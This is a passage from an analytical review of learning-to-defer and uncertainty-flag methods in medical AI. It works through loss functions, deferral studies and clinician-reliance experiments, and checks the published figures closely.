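C is 1 if the clinician was right about the case and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the model for giving a high share to the true diagnosis. The second rewards it for giving a high share to "defer", but only when the clinician was right.

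Suppose a mammogram shows cancer, and the network's shares are 0.5 for cancer, 0.2 for healthy and 0.3 for "defer".

| Clinician's answer | First term | Second term | Loss | Shares with the lowest loss on this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (wrong) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | Cancer 1 |
| Cancer (right) | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.90 | Cancer 0.5, "defer" 0.5 |

When a case is cancer and the clinician diagnoses it correctly, training rewards "cancer" and "defer" equally, so what the network learns depends on many similar cases. Suppose 70% of similar mammograms show cancer and clinicians are right about 90% of them. The best shares for "cancer", "healthy" and "defer" are then in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9, or 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the network defers because that option has the largest share. If clinicians were right about only 60%, the shares would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the network would diagnose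 cancer itself.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising the loss produces a model that defers when the clinician is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to learn any pattern. This version of the loss treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad and ignores the demand on the clinician's time, though a more general form can weight these factors differently.

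Developers can make the model specialise by multiplying the first term by a weight, α, whenever the clinician was right. With α below 1, the model concentrates on cases clinicians get wrong. This helps most when the model is too simple to learn everything. In a simulation with linear models, setting α to 0 gave a combined accuracy 6.4 percentage points higher than training two separate models, one to make the diagnosis and one to predict whether the expert would be right.

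The weight α also changes the deferral rule. In the example where clinicians are right 60% of the time, and assuming they are equally accurate on ill and healthy women, an α of 0.5 would reduce the figure for cancer from 0.7 to 0.49. That is below the 0.6 for "defer", so the system would hand the case to the clinicians, who are less likely to be right than the AI.

The medical test used CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, and another simulated expert, which was always right when the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube, and right 70% of the time otherwise. The new loss raised the combined system's best AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.04 on each of five findings, compared with training two separate networks. When the expert was right 70% of the time whether or not a device was present, the gain was 0.01 or less. The benefit therefore depends on clinicians having strengths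 and weaknesses that the model can recognise from the image, and real radiologists' errors are unlikely to follow such a simple pattern.

### Adding an ensemble's uncertainty

In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) trained an ensemble of 50 networks to make the diagnosis, then gave the 50 probabilities and two measures of uncertainty to a small network that either diagnoses or defers. They had no clinicians' answers, so they used the same deferral weight for every case, which means the system can learn where the AI is unreliable but not where clinicians are better.

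They compared it with a single network that had a "defer" output, at settings where both had the same F1 score on the cases each model did not defer. F1 normally combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Task | F1 | Deferred: single network | Deferred: two-stage | Sensitivity: single network | Sensitivity: two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, from discharge notes | 0.88 | 55% | 38% | 0.70 | 0.94 |
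| Other illnesses, from insurance records | 0.82 | 54% | 49% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Pleural effusion, from X-rays | 0.96 | 69% | 36% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Pneumothorax, from X-rays | 0.84 | 75% | 51% | 0.42 | 0.85 |

The F1 scores can't all be the standard kind. With a sensitivity of 0.42, F1 could not exceed 0.59 even with no false alarms, yet the table gives 0.84. The published figures fit an F1 calculated for the healthy patients instead of the ill ones. If anything, this makes the two-stage system look better, because the single network with the same reported score missed more than half of the collapsed lungs among the cases it did not defer. Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) gives the cleanest comparison because the two systems had similar sensitivity and specificity.

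The gain may come mostly from using 50 networks instead of one. For heart attacks, simply deferring the patients whose predictions varied most across the ensemble worked nearly as well. It had to defer 51% of patients to reach an F1 of 0.90, compared with 49% for the two-stage system.

Thresholds failed on the X-rays, but Liu and colleagues tested them with two weak uncertainty scores. One counted only how many networks voted for each diagnosis, and all 50 agreed on every X-ray. The other added up −P log P over the networks, where P is each network's probability of disease. This gives 0.23 when P is 0.1 but only 0.09 when P is 0.9, although the prediction is equally uncertain in both cases. Thresholding the entropy of the average probability would have been a fairer test. Liu and colleagues also removed patients until the ill and healthy groups were about equal in size, so the deferral rates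 would probably differ in an ordinary hospital population.

### Choosing an antibiotic

Learning to defer can also apply to treatment. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst et al., 2020) uses 15,806 urine infection samples from women treated at two Boston hospitals. Doctors must prescribe before laboratory tests show which drugs will work. They can choose a first-line antibiotic, or a broad-spectrum one that is more likely to work but encourages resistance if overused. The laboratory later tested every sample against all four drugs in the study, so the researchers could score choices the doctor had not made.

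Their model chooses one of the four drugs or defers. In the deferral experiment, a drug earned 0.92 points if it worked and another 0.08 if it was first-line. Deferring earned the same points as the doctor's prescription, plus a small bonus. Suppose the doctor chose a broad-spectrum drug that worked, when a first-line drug would have worked too. With a bonus of 0.05, deferring earns 0.92 + 0.05 = 0.97, less than the 1.00 for the first-line drug, so the model should prescribe. With a bonus of 0.10, deferring earns 1.02, so the model should defer.

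When the researchers raised the deferral rate from 45% to 85%, the model's advantage over doctors grew among the patients it didn't defer. For those patients, it reduced ineffective prescriptions by 2.0 percentage points at the lower deferral rate and 3.1 at the higher one, and broad-spectrum prescriptions by 20 and 29 points. The model therefore kept the cases where it could help most, but it kept far fewer cases, so the reduction in ineffective prescriptions across all patients shrank from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Boominathan and colleagues suggest that fewer interventions might reduce alert fatigue and make doctors more willing to follow the model's advice, but this can't be tested with the stored records.

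### Learned deferral against uncertainty scores

Wundram and Baumgartner asked whether training a model to defer is worth the extra effort. They used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, an eye disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres. They compared Liu and colleagues' two-stage method, a newer one-stage method and five uncertainty scores, all built on the same type of network. The test set was a tenth of the photographs, so it included only about 300 that showed glaucoma.

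The table gives the results with no cases deferred, on the main test set and on photographs from a camera not used for the training data.

| Method | AUROC | Sensitivity | AUROC, new camera | Sensitivity, new camera | Specificity, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.810 | 53% | 0.411 | 4% | 85% |
| Ensemble | 0.852 | 49% | 0.532 | 4% | 97% |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 71% | 0.583 | 71% | 21% |
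| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.827 | 65% | 0.575 | 29% | 81% |
| Bayesian network | 0.799 | 39% | 0.606 | 17% | 92% |
| Learned, one-stage | 0.836 | 64% | 0.567 | 58% | 51% |
| Learned, two-stage | 0.818 | 44% | 0.569 | 0% | 99% |

On the main test set, balanced accuracy rose as the softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network deferred more photographs. With the learned methods, it rose at first, then began to fall once the one-stage model deferred about 15% of photographs and the two-stage model about 40%. The two-stage model mostly deferred eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

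Monte Carlo dropout did worst, and its accuracy fell steadily as it deferred more cases. One possible reason is that Wundram and Baumgartner applied dropout only near the end of the network. They also measured uncertainty as the variance of ten outputs, which misses cases where all ten are close to 0.5.

Wundram and Baumgartner trained ten models per learned method with different cost settings, and slight changes in cost produced large jumps in the deferral rate. A hospital can instead train one model and choose the deferral rate by ranking cases. Mozannar and Sontag ranked X-rays by how far the model's "defer" output exceeded its highest diagnosis output, then deferred as many as they wanted from the top. Ranking would also solve a problem with the uncertainty scores, which were bunched so tightly near zero that a small change in the threshold could defer every photograph.

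The researchers then added five levels of noise and blur to the test photographs. Blur did little harm, but with noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network kept improving as they deferred more, and SWAG gave the best results overall. The two-stage model's accuracy fell at every deferral rate on noisy photographs. Lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes made the one-stage model defer fewer photographs.

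No method classified the new camera's photographs acceptably, so Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on them. A hospital would still want to know whether the uncertainty scores rose enough to serve as a warning. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 24 eyes with glaucoma and 117 without, so the differences between methods on this camera mean little.

Wundram and Baumgartner conclude that uncertainty scores are a promising alternative. Their study shows that training a "defer" output with a fixed penalty has little advantage over a good uncertainty score, but they note that they tested only two learned methods on one main dataset. A larger limitation is that neither method received any clinicians' answers, so the study can't show whether a model that had learned where clinicians make mistakes would do better.

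### Getting clinicians' answers

Training a model to defer requires the image, the reference standard and a clinician's answer for every case. Screening programmes already store clinicians' answers, but only from whoever was on duty for each case. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many people, since people tend to share the same weaknesses. But a model trained on pooled answers can't distinguish a trainee from a specialist.

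Another approach is to predict the missing answers. Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for 5,000 everyday photographs but none for another 50,000. They trained a network on the 5,000 to predict when people make mistakes, then used its predictions for the rest. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for two separate models and 95.2% for the people alone. *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* also generates artificial answers for cases an expert has not labelled, and its tests include a medical dataset.

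In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) address missing labels when several experts have each labelled only some of the cases. They use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing labels and refitting the model to them. They report that their method performs as well as or better than earlier ones.

### Several clinicians and a limited number of hours

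*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) gives the model a separate "defer" output for each clinician. The loss for choosing a clinician can add a fixed penalty for that person's time to the chance of an error. Suppose the AI would be wrong on 15% of a certain kind of case, a general radiologist on 8% and a specialist on 3%. With penalties of 0.03 for the general radiologist and 0.10 for the specialist, the expected losses are 0.15, 0.11 and 0.13, so the general radiologist gets the case. Without the penalties, the specialist would get every case of this kind and could soon have more than she can read.

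Nguyen and colleagues therefore limit the share of cases sent to each expert and to the AI. AlphaGalileo's *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy* says organisations can set these limits during training, and that the team also tested the method on chest X-rays and images of bone disease. A limit on average workload would not by itself prevent overload on a day when two radiologists are ill.

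### When the staff change

A model trained on one group of clinicians can be wrong about their replacements, or about the same clinicians once their practice changes. In the antibiotic study, doctors chose nitrofurantoin, a first-line drug, for 16% of the infections in the training years (2007 to 2013) and 35% in the test years (2014 to 2016), so the model had learned when to defer from prescribing habits that were out of date by the test years. Clinicians' accuracy may also change once a deferral system alters the mix of cases they read.

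*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a system that adapts to a new expert from a small set of that expert's past decisions. A network summarises those decisions as a profile, and the system uses both the profile and the image to decide whether to defer. The researchers report that its performance quickly approached that of a system trained on complete labels, in some tests with as few as 20 labelled examples per expert.

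But they used everyday images and ten simulated experts, each of whom was always right on some classes and always wrong on the others. Twenty examples can reveal a pattern like that. A radiologist who is right 95% of the time would make about one error in 20 cases, and would have a 36% chance of making none. A hospital would need hundreds of her readings to learn which kinds of case she finds difficult.

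*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* also builds a profile of the clinician from a few cases, but its deferral rule uses only the AI's confidence in its leading diagnosis and how good the clinician seems to be at that diagnosis. The rule isn't given the name of the disease, so it can't learn that a particular group of clinicians was bad at, say, pneumonia. The method gave better results with new experts in tests on medical images and on everyday photographs labelled by real people.

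*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids retraining by using conformal prediction to divide cases among several experts. This would make staff changes easier to handle, although a hospital would still need some record of each new clinician's strengths.

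## Showing clinicians an uncertainty flag beside the prediction

A hospital that doesn't want an AI to decide cases alone can show clinicians every prediction and flag the uncertain ones. Clinicians still read every case, but the flags may change how carefully they check each prediction. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that current software "will never say that it doesn't know".

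An uncertainty flag is meant to prompt clinicians to scrutinise the flagged predictions and give them good reason to rely on the rest. But they may also ignore a correct prediction because it is flagged, or trust a wrong one more because it isn't.

### Why one average can hide harm

To separate these effects, researchers have to sort cases by whether the AI was right and whether its prediction was flagged. In an invented example, clinicians diagnose 1,000 cases, each with two possible diagnoses, then see the AI's prediction for each and can change their answer. Without flags, they switch to the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements. With flags, they switch in 20% of disagreements when the prediction is flagged and 60% when it isn't.

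| AI's prediction | Cases | Clinicians right before seeing it | Switch to the AI when they disagree: no flags → flags | Final answers right: no flags → flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, unflagged | 750 | 90% | 40% → 60% | 705 → 720 |
| Right, flagged | 100 | 80% | 40% → 20% | 88 → 84 |
| Wrong, flagged | 100 | 60% | 40% → 20% | 36 → 48 |
| Wrong, unflagged | 50 | 60% | 40% → 60% | 18 → 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 84.5% | – | 847 → 864 |

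Overall accuracy rises from 84.7% to 86.4% when clinicians see uncertainty flags. But when the AI is wrong and its prediction has no flag, clinicians' accuracy falls from 36% to 24%, because the missing flag makes them less likely to catch the error. These cases make up only 5% of the total, so the drop has little effect on overall accuracy.

A fair test of uncertainty flags needs a comparison group that sees the same predictions without them. Comparing flagged with unflagged cases is not enough, because flagged cases are usually harder, and clinicians would be slower and less accurate on them even without a flag. The test also needs many cases, since a clinician who read 100 from this example would see only about five unflagged errors.

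*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* measured how often dermatologists changed their answers after seeing an AI's advice. They switched in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and the AI was wrong. By the usual definitions of these rates, the advice changed 139 answers from wrong to right and 82 from right to wrong, which fits the study's very small rise in accuracy. A study of uncertainty flags would need to measure both rates separately for flagged and unflagged predictions.

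### Clinicians who saw a confidence or uncertainty score

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) came closest to this design. They showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with the AI's prediction and an uncertainty score. Three predictions were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty and three were wrong with low uncertainty. None was right with high uncertainty, so the study can't show whether the scores led experts to reject correct predictions.

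The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance, but they don't say how many of those 12 responses involved low-uncertainty predictions. Nobody judged the images without the scores, so the scores may have helped, harmed or had no effect. The mix of cases was unrealistic, because half of the low-uncertainty predictions were wrong.

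The experts then saw which parts of the image contributed most to the uncertainty. This generally raised their confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. But when a wrong prediction had low uncertainty, confidence rose in four of the 15 responses. In all four, the experts said the highlighted areas matched their own doubts. An explanation can apparently make a wrong prediction more convincing by highlighting plausible areas of difficulty.

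Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 American clinicians, mostly radiologists, on breast ultrasound images. The clinicians read ten images without AI, ten with the AI's diagnosis, and 30 with both its diagnosis and its probabilities. For 20 of those 30, the system also marked the suspected tumour. The AI was right about 81% of the time, and the researchers counted any confidence below 90% as low.

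In a study by Rezaeian and colleagues, clinicians trusted low-confidence predictions less than predictions shown without a confidence score, agreed with them less, and took about 50% longer to make a diagnosis. The low score may have prompted this extra scrutiny, as a flag is meant to do. But everyone saw the displays in the same order, and the low-confidence images were probably harder, which could also explain the difference. The study also didn't separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

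The study's claim that high confidence led to overreliance is doubtful. The study reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence, which was statistically significant, and by 8.7 points with low confidence, which was not. For both results to be correct, the estimate for low confidence would have to be about 30 times less precise than the one for high confidence, although the two have similar precision for every other outcome. Swapping either the two falls or their p-values would remove the inconsistency, so the significant fall was probably 8.7 points, but it could belong to either confidence level. According to the abstract, high confidence also substantially increased trust, but that increase was not significant (p = 0.169).

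In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, displaying the AI's certainty had little effect on how sure dermatologists were of their own diagnoses. Without the display, their confidence averaged 7.54 when the AI was confident and 7.47 when it was uncertain. With the AI's certainty and an explanation of its prediction displayed, the averages were 7.82 and 7.69. The gap between confident and uncertain cases grew by only 0.06, and the dermatologists became more confident even when the display showed that the AI was uncertain.

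### When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in which 227 radiologists estimated the probability of several diseases from chest X-rays, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The reference standard was the combined judgement of five expert radiologists.

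*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which reanalysed the data, describes three designs covering 324 patients. In the first, 159 radiologists read some cases with AI and others without. In the second, 33 read every case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, the remaining 35 read 50 cases first without AI and then with it.

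The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their average performance, because they did better when its predictions were confident and worse when its predictions were uncertain. They did worse even though a low-confidence probability is itself a kind of warning. Seeing the probabilities also helped when the radiologists themselves were unsure and did harm when they were confident.

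Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on one patient's X-ray and estimates a 70% chance of pneumonia, and the AI also gives 70% because of the same shadow. The AI's estimate adds no new information, so the right estimate is still 70%. A radiologist who treated the two estimates as independent would arrive at odds of 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.4, a probability of 84%, which is too high.

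In the researchers' model, radiologists who give the AI too little weight still do better than they would without it, so the harm can only come from mistakenly treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own assessment. The researchers calculate that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's output.

The experiment can't show what a flag would add, because no group saw the AI's answers without the probabilities. Results were better when the AI's predictions were confident, but that is an average over correct and incorrect predictions, so it could hide some harm from confident errors.

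### Percentages, frequencies and words

How uncertainty is expressed may also matter. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues on skin cancer screening, in which expressing uncertainty as a frequency, such as "wrong in 3 of 10 cases like this", helped users adjust their reliance more appropriately and reduced confirmation bias. The paper also describes a qualitative study by Prabhudesai and colleagues, in which uncertainty information led 17 lay people to think more analytically and rely less on the system.

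Results from lay people may not apply to doctors. The dermatologists in the switching study kept their own answers more often than a general audience had in an earlier experiment on art, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. A warning that reduces overreliance in lay people could make doctors ignore correct advice more often than they already do.

A word such as "uncertain" is quicker to read than a percentage but hides differences between cases. With Rezaeian and colleagues' 90% cutoff, predictions with 50% and 89% confidence would both get the label "low". A system can show both a number and a label. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), radiologists saw a likelihood for each finding and a label of present or absent, with a cutoff of 0.6. The "AI flags" in that study are these labels, which mark predicted findings rather than uncertain ones. The studies by Rezaeian, Wang, Agarwal and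 their colleagues all used numbers, so their results don't show whether verbal labels would work better.

According to *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026), clinicians may ignore uncertainty information and treat the AI's output as simply right or wrong if the information is too complex or fits poorly into their work.

### A mammography study that used the radiologist's uncertainty

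Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, report that the AUROC for detecting cancer rose from 83.0% for unaided radiologists to 84.0% with AI and 84.3% when the AI decided cases the radiologist was uncertain about. A case counted as uncertain if the radiologist rated it 0 (incomplete assessment) or 3 (probably benign) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. This is the reverse of deferral to clinicians, where the clinician decides cases the AI is uncertain about.

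Four radiologists with two to five years of mammography experience each read 300 exams, 60 of them with cancer. For each exam, they recorded an answer, saw the AI's marks and risk score, and could then revise their answer. The researchers calculated the "uncertain cases" result afterwards by replacing the radiologists' uncertain ratings with the AI's decisions. They also calculated a "union" result by taking the more serious of the radiologist's and the AI's opinions, except for breasts that the radiologist had rated normal.

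| Who decides | How obtained | Sensitivity, specificity (main analysis) | Sensitivity, specificity (uncertain ratings included) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | Observed | 54.8%, 83.6% | 67.3%, 87.3% |
| Radiologist with AI | Observed | 59.0%, 82.4% | 70.5%, 86.5% |
| AI in uncertain cases | Calculated | 70.5%, 91.1% | 70.5%, 91.1% |
| Union | Calculated | 83.9%, 81.5% | 83.9%, 81.5% |

The main analysis overstates how well the calculated rules perform. It seems to count an uncertain rating as an error whether or not the woman has cancer, so any definite answer counts as an improvement. In the other analysis, letting the AI decide uncertain cases gives the same sensitivity as showing radiologists its output. The gain in sensitivity over unaided radiologists is not significant (p = 0.1), but specificity still rises. The abstract also reports the union's sensitivity of 83.9% alongside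 a specificity of 91.1%, which is the figure for the "uncertain cases" rule.

The exam set excluded mammograms that experts had rated 3, so many of the ambiguous ones were missing. Radiologists who saw the AI's output found a few more cancers and raised slightly more false alarms.

### A head CT system with a "No Prediction" label

*Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm* (Yoon, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which the uncertainty came from the AI. The system gave each slice of a head scan a probability of bleeding. It labelled a scan "high probability" if at least three slices reached 0.9, and "low probability" if no more than one slice exceeded 0.6. It labelled all other scans "No Prediction", so it abstained on them rather than showing a flag beside an answer.

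The researchers applied this to 1,000 consecutive scans and compared the labels with neuroradiologists' reports.

| Label | Scans | With bleeding or another urgent finding | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | 103 | 94 (91%) | 9.5% |
| No Prediction | 168 | 48 (29%) | 9.0% |
| Low probability | 729 | 43 (6%) | 3.0% |

Yoon and colleagues report 32% for the "No Prediction" group, but the published counts match that figure only if they include six masses that had no urgent findings. Patients in this group died about as often as those labelled "high probability", so a hospital should not treat an uncertain scan as a low priority.

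Of the 185 scans with urgent findings, 43 (23%) had the reassuring label. Nearly all of these showed small bleeds. Yoon and colleagues suggest that radiologists who know this could look harder for small bleeds in "low probability" scans. The label could equally make them look less carefully. The study can't show which would happen, because the neuroradiologists wrote their reports without seeing the labels.

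### Reading time, trust and frequent flags

Studies have found conflicting effects on reading time. Low confidence scores were associated with slower diagnoses in the breast ultrasound study. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of AI outlines on spinal scans, and average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds when they had uncertainty information. The prostate oncologists who used a coloured map were also faster. The results may differ because a map directs the clinician to a small area, whereas a low score for a whole image does not show where to look.

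Flags on diagnoses may therefore add to clinicians' workload. If clinicians took 50% longer on the 20% of cases with flags, they would have to spend 12.5% less time on each of the others to keep the total time the same. In the ultrasound study, high confidence scores did not make clinicians noticeably faster.

The physicians reviewing spinal outlines also trusted the AI more when they saw uncertainty information, rating their trust at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2. Residents' ratings rose by 0.9, which implies a rise of about 0.45 among the more senior physicians. Greater trust helps only if the outlines are accurate enough to justify it, and the least experienced doctors may be the least able to judge that.

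Frequent flags could also lead to flag fatigue, where clinicians stop paying attention to the flags and so may miss the errors they mark. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts and others in which trust collapsed after the AI made errors. Accurate AI makes fatigue more likely because most of its flags will mark correct predictions. If an AI is wrong on 5% of cases and flags 20%, at least three in four flagged predictions are correct, even if it flags every error.

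The experiments with confidence and uncertainty scores were too short to detect this. Wang and colleagues used nine images, and Rezaeian and colleagues showed confidence scores on 30. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce interruptions but leave more wrong predictions unflagged.

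## How clinicians decide when the AI withholds its answer

When an AI withholds its answer, a clinician has to decide without it. Most estimates of a deferral system's accuracy assume that she does this as well as she would in a hospital with no AI. She may do worse than that for two reasons. Cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too (the case-difficulty effect), and knowing that the AI has withheld its answer may change how she decides (the behaviour effect).

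Suppose an AI decides 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 97% of them right, while clinicians decide the other 300. Clinicians who read all 1,000 cases without AI would get 90% right.

| What happens on the 300 deferred cases | Clinicians right | Team right | Gain over clinicians alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians do as well as on an average case | 90% (270) | 94.9% | 4.9 points |
| The cases are harder | 80% (240) | 91.9% | 1.9 points |
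| The cases are harder and behaviour changes | 75% (225) | 90.4% | 0.4 points |

The behaviour effect is half the size of the case-difficulty effect here, but it removes most of the gain that was left.

Researchers can isolate the case-difficulty effect by comparing unaided clinicians' accuracy on the deferred cases with their accuracy on the rest. To isolate the behaviour effect, they have to keep the cases the same and compare clinicians who know that the AI withheld its answer with clinicians who have no AI. Simulations from stored readings can capture only the case-difficulty effect.

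### A test with 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, describe their study as the first to test this assumption on clinical decisions. They recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe breathing problem. The 45 cases came from real patients at one hospital. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination, or none. Clinicians rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100, then chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions. The reference standard came from at least four physicians who had reviewed each patient's full record.

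An AI made three predictions per patient, 135 in all. The researchers used the true diagnoses, rather than an uncertainty score, to choose 28 predictions to withhold. The AI's average accuracy was 10% on those 28 and 91% on the other 107. A real uncertainty score would withhold more correct predictions and let more wrong ones through, so the study shows how clinicians respond to an almost ideal abstention rule.

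Each clinician read nine cases, the first three without AI and the next six with AI predictions. Three of those six cases had at least one of the 28 bad predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the bad ones. Despite that wording, this is abstention rather than deferral, because the clinician decides every case whether or not the prediction is shown.

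The table covers only the 28 bad predictions.

| Outcome | No AI | Bad prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Diagnoses correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions absent but diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Treatment decisions correct, August 2025 version | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Diagnoses correct, August 2025 version | 66% | 56% | 64% |

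Abstention nearly restored diagnostic accuracy but recovered less than half of the lost treatment accuracy. With abstention, clinicians left untreated 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI.

The last two rows come from an earlier version of the paper, which led with the more favorable result for diagnosis. The current version moves diagnosis to an appendix. All six accuracy figures fell by two or three points between versions. The number of clinicians is the same, so the change probably comes from the statistical analysis. The estimates for diagnosis also became less certain. For clinicians without AI, the 95% interval widened from 56–75% in the August 2025 version to 49–76% in the current one. The August version found a significant rise in missed treatments but no significant fall in overall treatment accuracy.

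The same study shows roughly how much case difficulty matters. Without AI, clinicians made the right treatment decision for 76% of the conditions that the AI mostly got right, compared with 62% of those it mostly got wrong. For diagnosis, the figures were 80% and 63%. Difficulty therefore accounts for a 14-point gap in treatment accuracy, and abstention for a further 7 points. In diagnosis, difficulty accounts for 17 points and abstention for 1. The difficulty gap would probably be smaller with a real uncertainty score, which would also withhold some correct predictions.

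Abstention still gives the highest treatment accuracy across all 135 predictions. Clinicians who saw only the better predictions made the right treatment decision for 83% of those conditions. When the two groups of predictions are weighted by size, overall treatment accuracy is about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with abstention. A hospital that looked only at this average would choose abstention and might never notice the extra missed treatments.

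### How far to trust the result

Before seeing any predictions, clinicians in the abstention group had to pass a knowledge check on what the message meant. They could answer that the AI believed the condition was absent, that it believed the condition was present, or that it might believe either and they should make their own assessment. They had to choose the last answer to continue, and they could reread the instructions at any time. Missed treatments still rose, though passing the check doesn't show that a clinician will apply the right answer a few minutes later when reading a patient's X-ray.

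An appendix describes a fault in the randomisation that gave some clinicians the same case twice, first without AI and later with it. Jabbour and colleagues repeated their analysis without the second readings, found no effect on the results and kept those readings in the data. They excluded 13 people who had completed the survey unusually quickly at an odd hour and did not reply to a request to verify their medical training.

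A bigger weakness is that the three cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference between "no AI" and "AI abstains". A group that read all nine cases without AI would have controlled for this. The comparison between abstention and bad predictions doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned those groups at random and both saw the AI in the last six cases.

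The exploratory subgroups suggest that clinicians with less training depend more on the AI. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, about a quarter of the participants, got 68% of diagnoses right without AI, 45% when the AI gave bad predictions and 59% when it abstained. For physicians, the figures were 64%, 58% and 62%. Both groups missed more conditions when the AI abstained than when they had no AI, as did both clinicians who had used AI before and those who hadn't. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance because the groups were too small, and the interval for the 59% figure runs from 34% to 81%.

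### When people did better after a deferral message

An earlier experiment found the opposite effect on accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI had deferred all 80 photographs, but the participants didn't know it had deferred every one. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both.

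| | No prediction shown | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral message | 58.4% correct | About 57% correct |
| Deferral message | 61.9% correct | About 59% correct |

(The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from published averages.)

This design isolates the effect of the message better than the clinical study does, because the photographs appeared under all four conditions and no condition always came first. The message alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated more after guessing the photographs were hard, but they did not measure response times.

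The case-difficulty effect was much larger. Without seeing a prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time on the set that Bondi and colleagues used to design the deferral rule. Those volunteers were different people looking at mostly easier photographs, but the contrast shows that average human accuracy can be a very poor guide to accuracy on deferred cases when the AI defers only about 1% of them.

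Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy overall because wrong predictions influenced people more than right ones. Without a deferral message, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points and a right one raised it by 5.1. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was wrong on exactly half, but across all the photographs it deferred, it was right 57.7% of the time. If the two effects stayed the same, the average loss at that rate would be less than one point, and predictions would start to help once the AI was right on more than 63% of deferred photographs. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that predictions should always be hidden on deferred cases.

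Spotting a distant gazelle is also very different from treating heart failure. Two wildlife experts who took the same test did better with the deferral message, but Bondi and colleagues don't expect the results to hold across datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

### When most deferred cases have the same answer

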